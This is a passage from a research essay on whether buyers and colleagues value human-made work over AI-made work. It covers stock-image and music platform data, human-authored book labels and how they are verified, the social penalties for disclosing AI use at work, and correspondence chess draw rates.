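| Abel and Johnson | The end of a story | A named author supposedly wrote it | Higher ratings, no detectable premium in payment |
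| Friedrichsen and colleagues, third study | A song to listen to | A human-made song | Listeners would pay less after AI disclosure |
| Lane and colleagues, first auctions | A print to keep | A person made the image | Indifference |
| Imas and Mandel | A print to keep | A person made the artwork | Being the only copy added more to human work |

The same disclosure affected pop listeners more than dance listeners, so the type of good matters. People who want a minute's entertainment can get it from a good game no matter who designed it, but listeners who want to know what somebody felt or meant cannot get that from an AI's song. This fits Imas's distinction between commodities and relational goods, but it also suggests that not all creative work is relational.

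Ownership alone does not explain why buyers would pay more for human-made work, because they could keep the prints in both sets of auctions and Lane and colleagues still found them indifferent. The difference Imas and Mandel found concerned having something that others could not. That would favour a painter who sells originals over a journalist or designer whose work anyone can copy.

Buyers may also pay more when other people can see what they choose. Abel and Johnson note that their readers decided in private, whereas someone buying a human-written book in public might pay extra to show support for authors. Neither they nor Conlon and Schwardmann tested this by varying who could see a purchase. Buying for show would reward the appearance of human work, since the buyer's friends would see the label but not how the author wrote the book.

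The human contribution in these experiments ranged from making a whole picture to typing three messages. *Will AI art devalue human creativity?* reports that people, on average, valued art made by a person with an AI less than art made by a person alone. *Personalizing AI art boosts credit, not beauty* (2026) reports that people gave the human user more credit when the AI was personalised, but did not appreciate the pictures more. So a buyer might accept that someone contributed a lot to an AI-assisted picture and still not want to pay more for it.

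None of these experiments compared two works sold under the same human label, one by a person who had thought hard about it and one by a person who had approved an AI's first attempt. Buyers could respond to that difference only if they could see it. Of the signs of effort that Sultana and colleagues listed, participants most often picked videos of the work in progress. But Sultana and colleagues also report that signs of effort improved people's opinion of AI-generated work, so a video could raise the price of work the person on screen had contributed very little to.

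## Sales data, human-made labels and attempts to verify them

Experiments on what buyers pay for human work usually last a few minutes and concern one story, song or game. Evidence from ordinary shopping comes from an online marketplace for stock images, the ready-made pictures that businesses and journalists license. In December 2022, the marketplace announced that artists could sell AI-generated images if they labelled them. Buyers could see the labels and filter by them, and every image cost the same however the artist had made it.

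### An image marketplace before and after AI

The platform banned AI images that featured real brands, mainly for copyright reasons. Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, used this ban as a comparison. They collected about 3.3 million images by 62,000 artists and sorted them by search term. About 395 of the terms were brand names such as Starbucks, and over 1,400 were ordinary phrases such as "tennis ball".

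They then measured how much more the ordinary markets changed than the branded ones. If uploads under an ordinary term rose from 40 a month to 70, while uploads under a brand name rose from 40 to 50, they would attribute 20 of the 30 extra uploads under the ordinary term to AI.

After the platform began accepting AI images, uploads more than doubled and total sales grew, but sales of images made without AI fell by about a third. *Generative AI & Creative Goods* (Goldberg, 2026) gives revised estimates that differ in size but show the same direction for every change.

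| Change compared with markets closed to AI | 2025 estimate | 2026 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| All new images | +119% | +136% |
| New images made without AI | −20% | −15% |
| All active artists | +89% | +47% |
| Artists uploading images made without AI | −22% | −29% |
| All sales | +48% | +82% |
| Sales of images made without AI | −32% | −28% |

The 2025 column converts the paper's regression results from logarithms to percentages. The paper's introduction gives smaller increases of 78% for images and 39% for sales, which Waikar (2025) repeats in *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose*. These smaller figures appear to be the logarithmic results read as percentages.

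Human sellers started to leave before they had any AI images to compete with. The number of artists uploading images made without AI fell by about 16% during the six months the platform took to put its new policy into effect. The average quality of the remaining human images rose slightly, so Goldberg and Lam think the weaker artists left. They measured quality as the predicted chance that an image would have sold before AI arrived.

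All images had the same price, so buyers could not pay extra for human work, but they could have avoided the AI images without paying more. There is little sign that they did. The share of new images that sold fell by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 5.6 points for human images. If buyers had avoided AI, the overall share would have fallen much further than the human share. Someone who needs a picture of a driver at a petrol pump seems to care mostly that it fits the article, so stock images are closer to Imas's commodities than to relational goods.

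Uploads made without AI fell by about 17% in markets for pictures of people, compared with 23% elsewhere. The platform requires a signed release from anyone whose likeness appears in an image. Goldberg and Lam suggest that photographers can use these releases to set their work apart, since an AI-generated face may resemble somebody who never agreed to appear. If so, the smaller fall would be due to legal paperwork rather than a preference for human work.

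Branded markets are an imperfect comparison. Before the change, 82% of new images in branded markets sold, compared with 24% in ordinary markets. Some artists may also have moved into branded markets to escape AI, which would exaggerate the decline elsewhere. Goldberg and Lam got broadly similar results when they matched markets more closely. Their count of departing artists also includes people who kept selling but switched entirely to AI.

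Illustrators have reacted similarly on Pixiv, a Japanese site for sharing art. Kim, Jin and Lee (2026) found in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* that illustrators who drew characters popular with AI users, such as Pokémon, cut their uploads more than others did. Illustrators more exposed to AI also avoided the tags that AI images used and drew a wider range of characters.

### AI songs that few people play

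The music service Deezer also labels AI work, but its figures look much better for human musicians. Music In Africa's *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud* reports that the service received about 60,000 AI-generated tracks a day in January 2026, or 39% of all uploads. The share rose to 44% by April and passed half at its peak in June, with about 90,000 tracks a day, according to Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026).

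Yet Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026) reports that AI tracks accounted for only 1% to 3% of streams, and that 85% of those were fraudulent, compared with 8% across the whole catalogue. Fraudsters typically use software to play a track repeatedly and collect royalties. On these figures, people choosing to hear AI music accounted for between 0.15% and 0.45% of all streams.

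Deezer's low listening figures for AI songs are weak evidence that listeners reject AI songs more than picture buyers reject AI images. Deezer leaves AI tracks out of its automatic recommendations and credits its own measures for the low figures. New AI songs also compete with decades of famous recordings, so a fairer comparison would be with new songs by unknown human musicians. Deezer also counts any AI track that its software misses as human.

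The image marketplace let AI pictures appear in ordinary search results, while Deezer labelled AI songs and stopped promoting them. How a platform ranks AI work may therefore matter more to human sellers than whether the platform labels it, although neither dataset tests this directly.

### What "human-made" allows

Authors' organisations have put the label on human work instead. In the United States, the Authors Guild's *Human Authored FAQ* describes a mark for books with no more than a trivial amount of AI-generated text. Authors may use an AI tool that corrects spelling and grammar, but not one that rewrites whole sentences.

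The Writers' Union of Canada's *Human Authored Program* began in November 2026. Authors declare that the text is their own intellectual creation and the result of their "skill, labour, and judgment". The union limits the programme to members' books published since 2020 and, for now, to single-author books, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*.

Books By People, a British start-up, certifies books through their publishers. Its *Defending Organic Literature in an AI World* describes a short review based on accounts of how the author created the book, the manuscript's history and "signature analysis". The company also interviews the publishers and looks at copyright agreements, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's Norwegian report *Lanserer merkeordning for KI-fri litteratur*.

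| Scheme | AI use allowed | Who checks the book | What discourages a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors Guild | Spelling and grammar corrections, and very general brainstorming | Nobody, unless someone reports it | Legal action for breach of licence and trademark infringement |
| Writers' Union of Canada | Any use that does not generate text, including research and outlining | The author | A signed legal declaration |
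| Books By People | Help such as spelling and grammar checks | Books By People | A review before the book gets the mark |

These rules mostly certify who wrote the sentences. A Canadian novelist could ask an AI for a plot, a cast and a chapter-by-chapter outline, then write the prose and qualify for the label. A novelist who spent two years planning every scene but had an AI write the prose would not qualify, though they may have exercised more judgment over the book. The union's list of permitted uses is based on whether the AI generated text, even though the union's own definition mentions judgment.

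The Authors Guild began with similar rules and has since moved towards protecting human thinking too. Its *Clarifications Regarding the Human Authored Certification Terms* explains that the terms originally allowed AI for brainstorming and outlining. After authors complained, the Guild agreed that a detailed AI outline could replace human creativity, so it deleted both words from the definition. It now allows such help only "at a very high level" and says that using AI to develop characters and plot is against the spirit of the mark.

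But the Guild also concedes that its definition covers only the text. An author who had an AI plot the book and then signed the licence would violate the spirit of the scheme, but might not break the promise they signed. This would be even harder to prove, because an AI's plot leaves no AI-written sentences in the book.

### Whether the labels sell books

Authors want these labels. Britain's Society of Authors launched a sister scheme in March 2026, and Dillon (2026), in *Human Authored*, reports that over 1,400 authors registered more than 2,000 books in its first six months. These registrations don't show whether the labels lead readers to buy more books. Registration is free for Guild members and costs other authors $10 a title, so an author might register on the small chance that it helps.

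Books By People had signed up five publishers by October 2026 and expected the first books with its mark by the end of the year, according to 中央社's *買書還要驗明正身？* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. Britain's Intellectual Property Office has registered the mark and approved its rules, but doesn't check individual books.

In music, some independent artists and record labels have begun to call their work "Human-First". In *'Human-First' Is a Promise Nobody Can Check Yet* (Hypebot, 2026), Cynthia Zhu of the music company HeartMuLa quotes a claim that musicians who do this are gaining ground, but she gives no sales figures. The image marketplace can't show whether buyers value a human-made label either, because its prices were fixed and it required labels wherever it allowed AI.

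None of this evidence shows that a human-made label has raised a work's price or sales. An online bookshop could test this by showing the label to a random half of the people who view a certified book, then comparing how many in each half buy it. If it also varied the price, it could measure how much more people would pay for a labelled book. The experiments on labels give some reason to expect a small effect for stories and a larger one for pop songs.

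### A promise or a proof

One of the first questions John Degen, chief executive of the Canadian union, received about its label was how the union would verify honest use. In *What "Human Authored" Means… to Humans* (The Book (and Bird) Room, 2026), Degen replies that the declaration is "not about proof. It's about a promise." He has years of drafts that could support such a declaration for a recent novel, but he objects to a culture in which writers must prove they are human. Nearly 100 authors had registered by the morning after the launch.

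The Guild defends self-certification on more practical grounds. Every author who signs a publishing contract promises that the work is original, and publishers rely on that promise because breaking it has legal consequences. The Guild verifies authors' identities, limits how many new titles each may register in a year and lists every registration in a public database. These measures would stop somebody from registering hundreds of AI-written books under invented names, but would do little to stop an established novelist from registering a single AI-written book.

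Zhu's criticism of the music labels also applies to books. An artist's word is most reliable when the artist makes no money from it. As a label attracts more buyers, dishonest sellers have more reason to use it, so the label becomes less trustworthy.

Degen's position is stronger than this makes it sound, because many people keep promises that nobody can enforce. Of the surveyed ICML reviewers who had agreed not to use AI, more than three-quarters said they had kept to it. If authors were equally honest, roughly three in four marked books would deserve the mark. That share is above the 60% that honest makers needed to make a profit in the earlier example of fakes driving out genuine work.

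But an author with a false label might earn money as well as save time, whereas cheating reviewers only saved time. Cheaper AI would also raise the threshold. A label based on promises therefore works best while it is worth little, which may be why the schemes have not yet had serious problems.

The Guild says that the risks of misusing its mark would "most certainly" outweigh any benefit. That depends on how often it catches people. If a false mark earned an author an extra $5,000 and the Guild had a 1 in 50 chance of discovering it, honesty would pay better only if the author expected damages of more than $250,000 when caught. The Guild plans to have at least one staff member watch for misuse, and warns that enforcement costs could easily reach six figures.

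Zhu would ask for the promise when a musician uploads a song. Distributors already make musicians agree to terms and can close the accounts of those who break them. Zhu also wants musicians to specify what AI did, since "AI was involved" could mean a tool that adjusted the volume or a synthetic lead singer. The risk of losing an account would give the promise more weight, and the detail would make it more informative, but distributors would still need some way to detect lies.

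### Detection software and false accusations

The cheapest way to check is software that estimates whether an AI wrote a text. The Guild does not use it because it knows of no truly reliable test. In the tests on conference reviews, detectors were accurate in easy cases but made more errors on text written partly by a human and partly by an AI. Pangram's software labelled 3.1% of human-written reviews as AI-written after an AI had polished them.

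If the 3.1% rate applied to the 2,000 books in the British scheme, and every author had used AI only for polishing, the detector would wrongly flag about 62 of them. The rate could be lower for novels because they give a detector far more text than reviews do. An AI that only fixed spelling would also leave fewer traces than the AI systems in that test. The 3.1% figure is therefore a reason for caution about mixed writing, but it doesn't estimate the error rate for novels.

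Even a very good detector produces many false accusations if few people cheat. The table below is based on a hypothetical detector that catches 90% of AI-written books and wrongly flags 1% of human-written ones.

| AI-written books among 10,000 | AI-written books flagged | Human books flagged | Share of accused authors who are innocent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1,800 | 80 | 4% |
| 500 | 450 | 95 | 17% |
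| 100 | 90 | 99 | 52% |

Certification schemes probably attract authors who care about writing their own books, so their members may be closer to the bottom row than the market as a whole. A detector would then be least trustworthy for the people who had signed the promise. Degen complains that amateur investigators feed writers' work into detectors without permission, and that many of their early targets were emerging authors of colour who had won prizes or contracts. If people choose whom to test out of prejudice, false accusations will fall mainly on the groups they choose, even when the software has the same error rate for everyone.

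In March 2026, the publisher Hachette withdrew *Shy Girl*, a horror novel by Mia Ballard, from future publication over concerns that she had used AI (Waring, 2026, *Should we label books as written by humans?*). Ballard denies having personally used AI to write it. The withdrawal shows that Hachette was prepared to act on a suspicion, but it does not establish how the book was written.

Waring regards the human-authored mark as a safeguard against such cases. A mark based on the author's word would have added little here, since authors already promise original work in their publishing contracts. An author could also sign in good faith and be wrong, because an editor or co-writer could have used AI without telling them. A dated record of drafts would be more useful, because it could support an innocent author's denial or show when somebody else's text entered the manuscript.

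Hachette's decision also changes authors' incentives, since losing a book deal may frighten a novelist more than a lawsuit over a logo. But if a publisher acts on weak evidence, honest authors who are accused lose their deals too, which reduces the advantage of being honest.

### Drafts, interviews and audits

Books By People relies on records of the writing process because it is hard to tell from finished prose who wrote it. Early notes, abandoned chapters and editors' corrections show a book changing over months. To fake them, an author would have to invent the mistakes as well as the final version, which takes more work than signing a declaration.

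A drafting history is becoming easier to fake, however. An AI that can write a novel can also write three worse drafts of it, and somebody could type them into a word processor over several weeks to make the history convincing. An interview would be harder to fake if the questioner asked why a character changed between drafts, or what a missing chapter was for. It would also come closer to testing the author's thinking. An author who had taken the plot from an AI might struggle to explain it, though a well-prepared one could learn the answers.

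Checks like these take people's time, and Books By People advertises its certification as quick. If a reader spent ten hours carefully reviewing one book's drafts at $30 an hour, the review would cost $300. A publisher expecting to sell 3,000 copies could recover this by adding ten cents to the price of each, but an author expecting to sell 100 would have to add $3. Thorough certification may therefore suit publishers' larger titles, while self-published authors rely on promises.

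The image marketplace has the strongest enforcement of any scheme described here. People and software screen every submission for undeclared AI use, and an artist caught lying has their account suspended and loses all their images. An artist with 5,000 pictures on sale would risk the income from all of them by mislabelling one. Fixed prices also help, because a mislabelled picture earns no more per sale than a correctly labelled one.

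This would be hard to copy for books. A novelist may have only a few titles, and a bookshop or a writers' union cannot take all of an author's work off sale. Larger penalties would also require better evidence, since deleting 5,000 pictures over one false alarm does far more harm than wrongly refusing a logo.

### Paying for answers from people

Polling firms pay people to answer surveys, and AI companies pay people to rate a model's answers or write better ones. These buyers want human judgment itself. A reader may enjoy an AI-written novel until they learn who wrote it, but survey answers copied from an AI are almost worthless to a polling firm even if the firm never finds out, because it could have asked the AI directly for a fraction of a cent.

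The workers have a different incentive. A rater paid $0.50 per comparison earns $6 an hour at five minutes each, but $60 an hour by pasting both answers into a chatbot and copying its choice in 30 seconds. Paying by the hour would remove the reason to rush, but raters would still be tempted to let a chatbot do the work.

ICML's reviewers give some idea of how many people break a rule against AI. In the anonymous survey after the conference, 22.5% of the reviewers banned from using a language model admitted using one. They were judging work in their own field, the organisers knew who they were, and their own papers could be rejected if they were caught. Online raters and survey respondents often have less at stake in their answers, so their rate could well be higher, and the ICML figure is a poor substitute for measuring it directly.

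Copied answers do more damage than careless ones because they shift the result toward the AI's choices, while random clicks mostly add noise. Suppose 60% of people prefer the first of two answers, and an AI picks that answer 90% of the time. If 30% of raters copy the AI, the buyer will find that 69% prefer the first answer. Hiring ten times as many raters would make that estimate more precise but no closer to 60%.

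A company that trained its next model on these ratings would be training it to give answers that the previous model rates highly. The company could have trouble noticing, because buyers often judge raters by how much they agree with each other. Two honest raters might agree on 70% of comparisons, while two who copied the same chatbot would agree on nearly all. A buyer who paid bonuses for agreement would therefore reward raters for copying instead of judging for themselves.

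The usual check, planting questions with known answers, fails for the same reason. It catches people who click at random, but an AI will answer most such questions correctly. A buyer could instead hide instructions for an AI in the task, as ICML did, but this works best for written answers and is less useful for ratings, where the worker only clicks.

Buyers who need to be sure could watch people work, either in a supervised room without phones or in face-to-face interviews. This would cost far more per answer, so a firm with a fixed budget would have to choose between 10,000 answers of uncertain origin and perhaps a few hundred from people it had watched. In the example above, the smaller set would be the better purchase, because the margin of error with 400 honest answers would be about 5 percentage points, less than the 9-point bias in the larger sample.

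## Experiments and surveys on the reputation of people who use AI

Book buyers and polling firms rarely meet the people whose work they pay for, but colleagues and managers see each other every day. Disapproval at work could therefore discourage someone from deferring to an AI even where no law or customer would. This keeps people thinking only if they respond by relying on the AI less, and they might instead keep using it without telling anyone.

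### How people judge AI users

*Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with 4,439 people. In one, 497 people imagined using either generative AI or an ordinary dashboard tool at work (Dolan, 2025, *People who use AI may pay a social price*). Compared with the dashboard group, those who imagined using AI expected others to think them lazier, less competent and easier to replace, and said they would be less likely to mention the tool.

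Their fears were justified. Another 1,215 people read about employees who had received help from AI, from a colleague or from nobody. They rated the employees who used AI as lazier, less competent and less independent than the others, whatever the employee's age, gender or occupation, so the penalty was not just for needing help. These results suggest that letting a colleague do your thinking would hurt your reputation less than letting an AI do it.

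Reif and colleagues also had 1,718 people act as managers and choose between job candidates who used AI every day and candidates who never did. The managers' pay depended on how well their candidate performed. Managers who did not use AI tended to choose candidates who did not use it, while managers who used it often were more likely to choose the daily users. In an experiment with 1,006 people, the penalty disappeared when the job involved a digital task suited to AI, such as sending personalised emails. All these judgments were first impressions of strangers, and Reif told Dolan that the penalty might be weaker between people who already work together.

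*The AI Penalty* (Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 studies, with 4,956 participants, in which people paid less to workers who had used AI, including when the payments to gig workers were real. Participants cut pay partly because they thought AI users had made less effort and partly because they doubted that the workers had supplied the core ideas. The second reason is closer to a demand for genuine participation, since someone can use AI a lot and still supply the ideas.

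Some people will pay to punish AI users. Niszczota and Grützner (2026), in *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, gave 491 people in Britain 40 pence each, which they could keep or spend on destroying part of a stranger's £1 bonus. Each penny spent destroyed five pence. The strangers had earned their bonuses by correctly counting emojis in five pictures, and could click a button to see an AI's answers. Participants destroyed an average of 10% of the bonus if the stranger had not used the AI and 36% if they had used it for all five pictures. The median in the second case was 20%, so a harsh minority raised the average.

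### Admitting AI use and being found out

Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The transparency dilemma*, studied how admitting to AI use affects trust. They ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, according to the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025). The university's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* reports that students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor had used AI for grading, investors trusted firms 18% less when their advertisements disclosed AI, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Neither different wording nor compulsory disclosure prevented the loss.

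Workers lose more trust when their AI use is exposed than when they admit it, but one who cares only about reputation may still do better by hiding it. Suppose a designer would lose 20% of a client's trust by admitting AI use and 40% by being exposed. The designer would then lose less trust on average by hiding it if the chance of exposure is below 50%.

Schilke and Reimann suggest that strict enforcement with AI detectors could motivate people to disclose that they use AI. But in the conference reviews, detectors did worst on text that mixed human and AI writing, which many office workers produce.

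Niszczota and Grützner's results also show an incentive to lie about AI use. In one part of their experiment, participants knew only what strangers said about their use of AI. They destroyed 32% of a stranger's bonus if the stranger admitted using it for every picture, but only 11.5% if the stranger claimed not to have used it. A heavy user could therefore have saved about 21 pence of a £1 bonus by lying. The possibility of lying slightly hurt honest non-users, because participants destroyed only 9.7% when they knew for certain that the stranger had not used AI.

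*Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026) suggests that freelancers may be especially tempted to hide AI use because their future work depends on clients' public reviews.

### Making AI use visible to an evaluator

In the most direct test of whether reputation changes behaviour, workers could not hide their use of AI. For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2026) hired 450 American freelancers through Upwork, an online job marketplace, to sort 50 blurred images into categories such as bears, clocks and ovens. For each image, a worker chose a category and then saw the recommendation of an AI that was right 85% of the time. If the two differed, the worker could keep their own answer or switch to the AI's.

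A personnel specialist would score the workers, and 30% of them would get a second job at double the pay. Almog told a random third of the workers that the specialist would see only their final accuracy, and told the rest that the specialist would also see how often they had switched. Everyone knew that the specialist had been told to predict who would be most accurate at the same AI-assisted task, so the specialist had no official reason to mark workers down for using AI.

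| | Specialist sees accuracy only | Specialist also sees AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Images on which workers switched to the AI's answer | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Disagreements in which workers switched | 64% | 56% |
| Accuracy before seeing the AI's answer | 55.3% | 56.1% |
| Final accuracy | 79.1% | 76.4% |

Visibility made the workers defer less, but it also made them less accurate. They kept their own answer in 44% of disagreements instead of 36%. Accuracy fell by 2.7 percentage points while switching fell by 4.3, so they got about 63 fewer answers right for every 100 extra recommendations they rejected.

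Workers whose AI use was visible do not seem to have thought any better. They spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but the difference in accuracy at that stage was not statistically significant. Almog also took the results of the workers whose AI use was private and cancelled 14% of their switches to the AI's answer at random. This reduced their average gain from using the AI from 23.8 percentage points to 20.4, almost the same as the visible group's 20.3, which suggests that the visible group's extra rejections of the AI's recommendations were no better than random.

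The design limits what the experiment can show about thinking, because everyone had to form a judgment and give an answer before seeing the AI's recommendation. A reviewer who signs files unread might respond to visibility by starting to read them, or by rejecting a few at random to look independent.

Almog found that workers feared seeming to lack confidence in their own judgment. They could choose one trait for their employer to praise in public feedback. In the private group, 12% of workers chose confidence in their judgment, compared with 26% of those told that the feedback would also reveal their AI use. Telling workers that the specialist already knew about their good records did not reduce the effect.

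Workers also penalised each other for using AI. Almog asked 93 of those who returned for the second job to score other workers, and paid them according to how accurate their matched partner was. They added about 1 point for each percentage point of accuracy and took off 0.36 points for each percentage point of AI use.

Almog's model shows how such a penalty affects decisions. Suppose the AI's answer has a probability *κ* of being right, and the evaluator treats each point of AI use as equivalent to losing *λ* points of accuracy. A worker who wants the highest score should switch only if the probability that their own answer is right is below

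*κ* − *λ*

With *κ* at 85% and *λ* at 0.36, the worker should keep any answer they are more than 49% sure of. If only accuracy mattered, the threshold would be 85%.

Expecting a human judge may also discourage people from getting help. Participants in *When an AI Judges Your Work* (2026) used outside help twice as often when they expected an AI to assess them as when they expected a person to. The experimenters treated pasted text as a sign of outside help, so someone who retyped a chatbot's answer to avoid a human judge's disapproval would have appeared to be working alone.

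### Surveys of hidden use

The most widely reported figures on concealment come from a survey by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, which covered over 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, according to Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025). HCAMag's *Workers admit to hiding use of AI in their work* reports that 57% worldwide had avoided revealing their use of AI at work or had not been transparent about it.

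A newer survey suggests much more openness. The software company Atlassian surveyed 1,006 American knowledge workers in April and May 2026. In its *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring*, 94% reported using AI at work, and nearly 80% said they were open about it with managers and colleagues.

The two surveys do not show that concealment has fallen, because they covered different countries and jobs and asked different questions. Someone who is usually open about using AI but once kept quiet about it might count as concealing it in one survey but not in the other.

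Both surveys also rely on honest answers about something people may have reason to hide. Almog cites work by Ling, Kale and Imas showing that people under-report AI use even in a university survey, where little is at stake. For this reason, *Academics and Generative AI* (2025) inferred academics' attitudes from their answers to practical questions instead of asking about them directly. Employees of a company that praises AI use may instead exaggerate how much they use it and how openly. A better survey would compare workers' answers with their employer's records of AI use, although those records would miss AI use on personal phones.

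### Whether the penalty is fading

The best evidence that the stigma can disappear comes from a study at Microsoft. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) had 447 of the company's software engineers each review the same four pieces of code. The researchers randomly labeled each piece's author as junior or senior, and as having used AI or not. The AI label had no detectable effect on how engineers rated the code or its author, but the engineers rated both lower when the author was labeled junior.

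In an earlier experiment on the same kind of work, reported in Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, engineers who believed an author had used AI rated the author's competence 9% lower, although the code was identical. Butler and colleagues report that this penalty was 0.46 standard deviations among reviewers who had not adopted AI and 0.02 among those who had.

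At that company, 41% of the engineers had adopted AI. If the two penalties stayed the same as adoption spread, the average penalty would fall from about 0.28 standard deviations at 41% adoption to 0.03 at 98%, roughly the share of Microsoft's participants who used AI to write code. That would be too small for the Microsoft experiment to detect. However, the calculation assumes that late adopters come to share the early adopters' views, and people whose employers force them to use AI may go on disapproving of it.

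The Microsoft result also has weaknesses. The company sells AI coding tools, so its engineers are unusually likely to accept them. Butler and colleagues did not check whether each participant had noticed the label, though comments mentioned AI more often when it was on the label. They also compared authors labeled as having used AI with authors explicitly labeled as not having used it. Niszczota and Grützner found that people are suspicious of such denials. That suspicion could have lowered the comparison group's ratings and hidden part of any penalty for using AI.

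In spring 2026, Atlassian still found a large penalty for disclosing AI use. Its researchers showed 961 American knowledge workers the same email from an imaginary colleague. Participants were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend the colleague for a prominent project if the colleague disclosed using AI than if the colleague did not mention it. When the colleague said they had used AI to support the team and the client, 51% of participants were willing to recommend them, compared with 43% when the stated reason was to save time. Both figures were lower than when the colleague did not mention AI.

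So a penalty can persist even when almost everyone uses AI, though acceptance also seems to matter. In Atlassian's experiment, the laziness penalty almost disappeared among participants whose workplaces celebrated AI use, and these participants rated AI users as more efficient than people who had not mentioned AI. But Atlassian did not assign people to workplaces at random, and AI enthusiasts may choose employers who share their views. Schilke and Reimann found that favourable attitudes to technology weakened the loss of trust without removing it.

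### When nearly everyone uses AI

If only a few people in an office use AI, using it may seem to reveal something about their character. Once everyone uses it, it no longer sets anyone apart. *Inspired or entitled?* argues that colleagues will then respond less to whether someone used AI and more to what they produced with it. A worker who deferred fully to a good AI would do well by that standard.

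The stigma could also reverse. Molly Sands, who leads the Atlassian research team, says that in the technology industry, people who don't use AI at all have to explain themselves. In Almog's model, an evaluator who rewards AI use makes workers switch to the AI's answer even when they have good reason to trust their own. If each point of AI use were worth 0.15 points of accuracy, a worker with an 85%-accurate AI would get the best score by switching every time, even when they were 99% sure the AI was wrong. Workers who wanted to be well thought of would then always defer to the AI, and their answers would be less accurate than if nobody were watching.

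Some people might still admire unaided work, perhaps more so as it became rare, but they would have trouble identifying it. Suppose that half of 100 workers use AI and a fifth of the users deny it. Sixty people then claim to work unaided, and 50 of them are telling the truth. If 94 use AI and a fifth of them deny it, about 25 people make the claim and only 6 are telling the truth. Most of the admiration would then go to people hiding their AI use, unless those who worked without AI could do so in front of witnesses, as players in supervised contests do.

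## Unaided skill in chess, Go and mathematics

Supervised contests let people prove that they work without AI, and chess players still hold them long after machines overtook people. A computer beat world champion Garry Kasparov in a match in 1997, and today's chess engines are far stronger than any human.

The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) lets players use engines in correspondence chess, which they play from home over months or years. In over-the-board chess, two people play in the same room and may not consult anything. The pieces move the same way in both versions, so they allow an unusually close comparison between work with AI and work without it.

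### Human contests after machines won

In late 2026, Gukesh D of India defended the world chess title in Geneva against Javokhir Sindarov of Uzbekistan. Lichess' *WCC 2026 Round 9* (2026) describes a game in which both players ran very short of time. Gukesh was close to losing until Sindarov blundered on move 32, and they agreed to a draw nine moves later. An engine would not have needed to hurry, but a contest without time trouble and blunders would have been duller to watch.

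The organisers of the world chess championship use AI to present the human play. ChessBase's *World-сlass commentary meets cutting-edge technology at Salesforce FIDE World Championship Match* (2026) reports that the official broadcast combined expert commentators with AI tools that predicted moves and estimated each player's chances of winning. Viewers could therefore see a player's mistake before the player did. The match was also named after Salesforce, which sells AI to businesses.

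Chess seems to have gained followers in the age of engines. Craig Clawitter, an American chess instructor, told Michigan Public (2025) that its popularity had recently exploded. That is one teacher's impression, and a popular game can still be a tiny share of the economy, as Trammell's figures on performers suggest. Still, people played at the board in Geneva even though a machine could have done the job.

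Mistakes also keep the outcome of human contests uncertain until late. The Spectator Australia reports that fewer than a quarter of the slow games in Magnus Carlsen's five world championship matches had a winner, because modern players make far fewer errors than their predecessors. Engines playing each other draw even more often, so the organisers of the Top Chess Engine Championship start games from risky, unbalanced positions.

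### From freestyle teams to drawn games

When people first played chess with the help of engines, the human contribution seemed to matter a great deal. In freestyle chess, an online format of the 2000s, players could use any help they liked. Before the tournament's final, ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) concluded that the strongest chess player on the planet was a grandmaster with a computer.

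Four days later, two amateurs from New Hampshire won the tournament with three computers and four engines. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reports that they beat a team of a grandmaster and another strong player by 2.5 to 1.5. Some of their opponents were rated 1,000 points higher. Under the standard rating formula, a player that much weaker would expect to score about 0.3% of the points without help. The amateurs had apparently become very good at using engines, a human skill but a different one from playing chess. Some people suspected that a top grandmaster had helped them. Kasparov denied involvement and added that such help would have been legal, since "only the moves they played count."

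The skill lost much of its value quickly. In one freestyle tournament with 112 entrants, about half let their engines play automatically (Nickel 2007, *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*). An engine running alone on 32 processors came first in the qualifying stage. Five of the ten qualifiers were engines without human help, so unattended engines qualified at about the same rate as teams with a human. The engines may have had better hardware, which would hide some human contribution, but no grandmaster qualified, and the amateurs' team from 2005 finished 54th.

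Unattended engines had caused technical problems, so the organisers considered making people enter the moves by hand. This would have kept a person at each computer without requiring them to think about the game. Nickel, who also played, could not tell during one game whether the opponent was an engine alone or a person using an engine.

Correspondence players have much more time to add something of their own. After winning the 28th world championship, Leonardo Ljubicic told an interviewer that success depended on having the patience to "feed the computer with more good ideas than your opponent" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2016). Players drew 87% of the games in that final.

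The 32nd final has almost the same figure, with 119 of 136 games drawn, according to a chess.com forum post, *32nd iccf wc statistics*. That figure is misleading because one player lost 13 of the other 17 games. Without that player's games, 116 of 120 were drawn, or 97%.

*Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) records 126 draws and ten wins in the 33rd final. All ten wins resulted from the death of the former champion Aleksandr Dronov during the event. The ten players who received those wins shared the title. The other six had drawn with Dronov, so they finished half a point behind without losing a game. In the 34th final, 54% of games had finished by August 2026, and all of them were draws (Tani, 2026, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*).

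| World correspondence final | Share of finished games drawn | Where the wins came from |
|---|---|---|
| 28th, ended 2016 | 87% | The champion won four games and lost none |
| 32nd, ended 2022 | 88% | One player lost 13 of the 17 decisive games |
| 33rd, ended 2025 | 93% | A player's death |
| 34th, in August 2026 | 100% | No wins |

### What correspondence players still add

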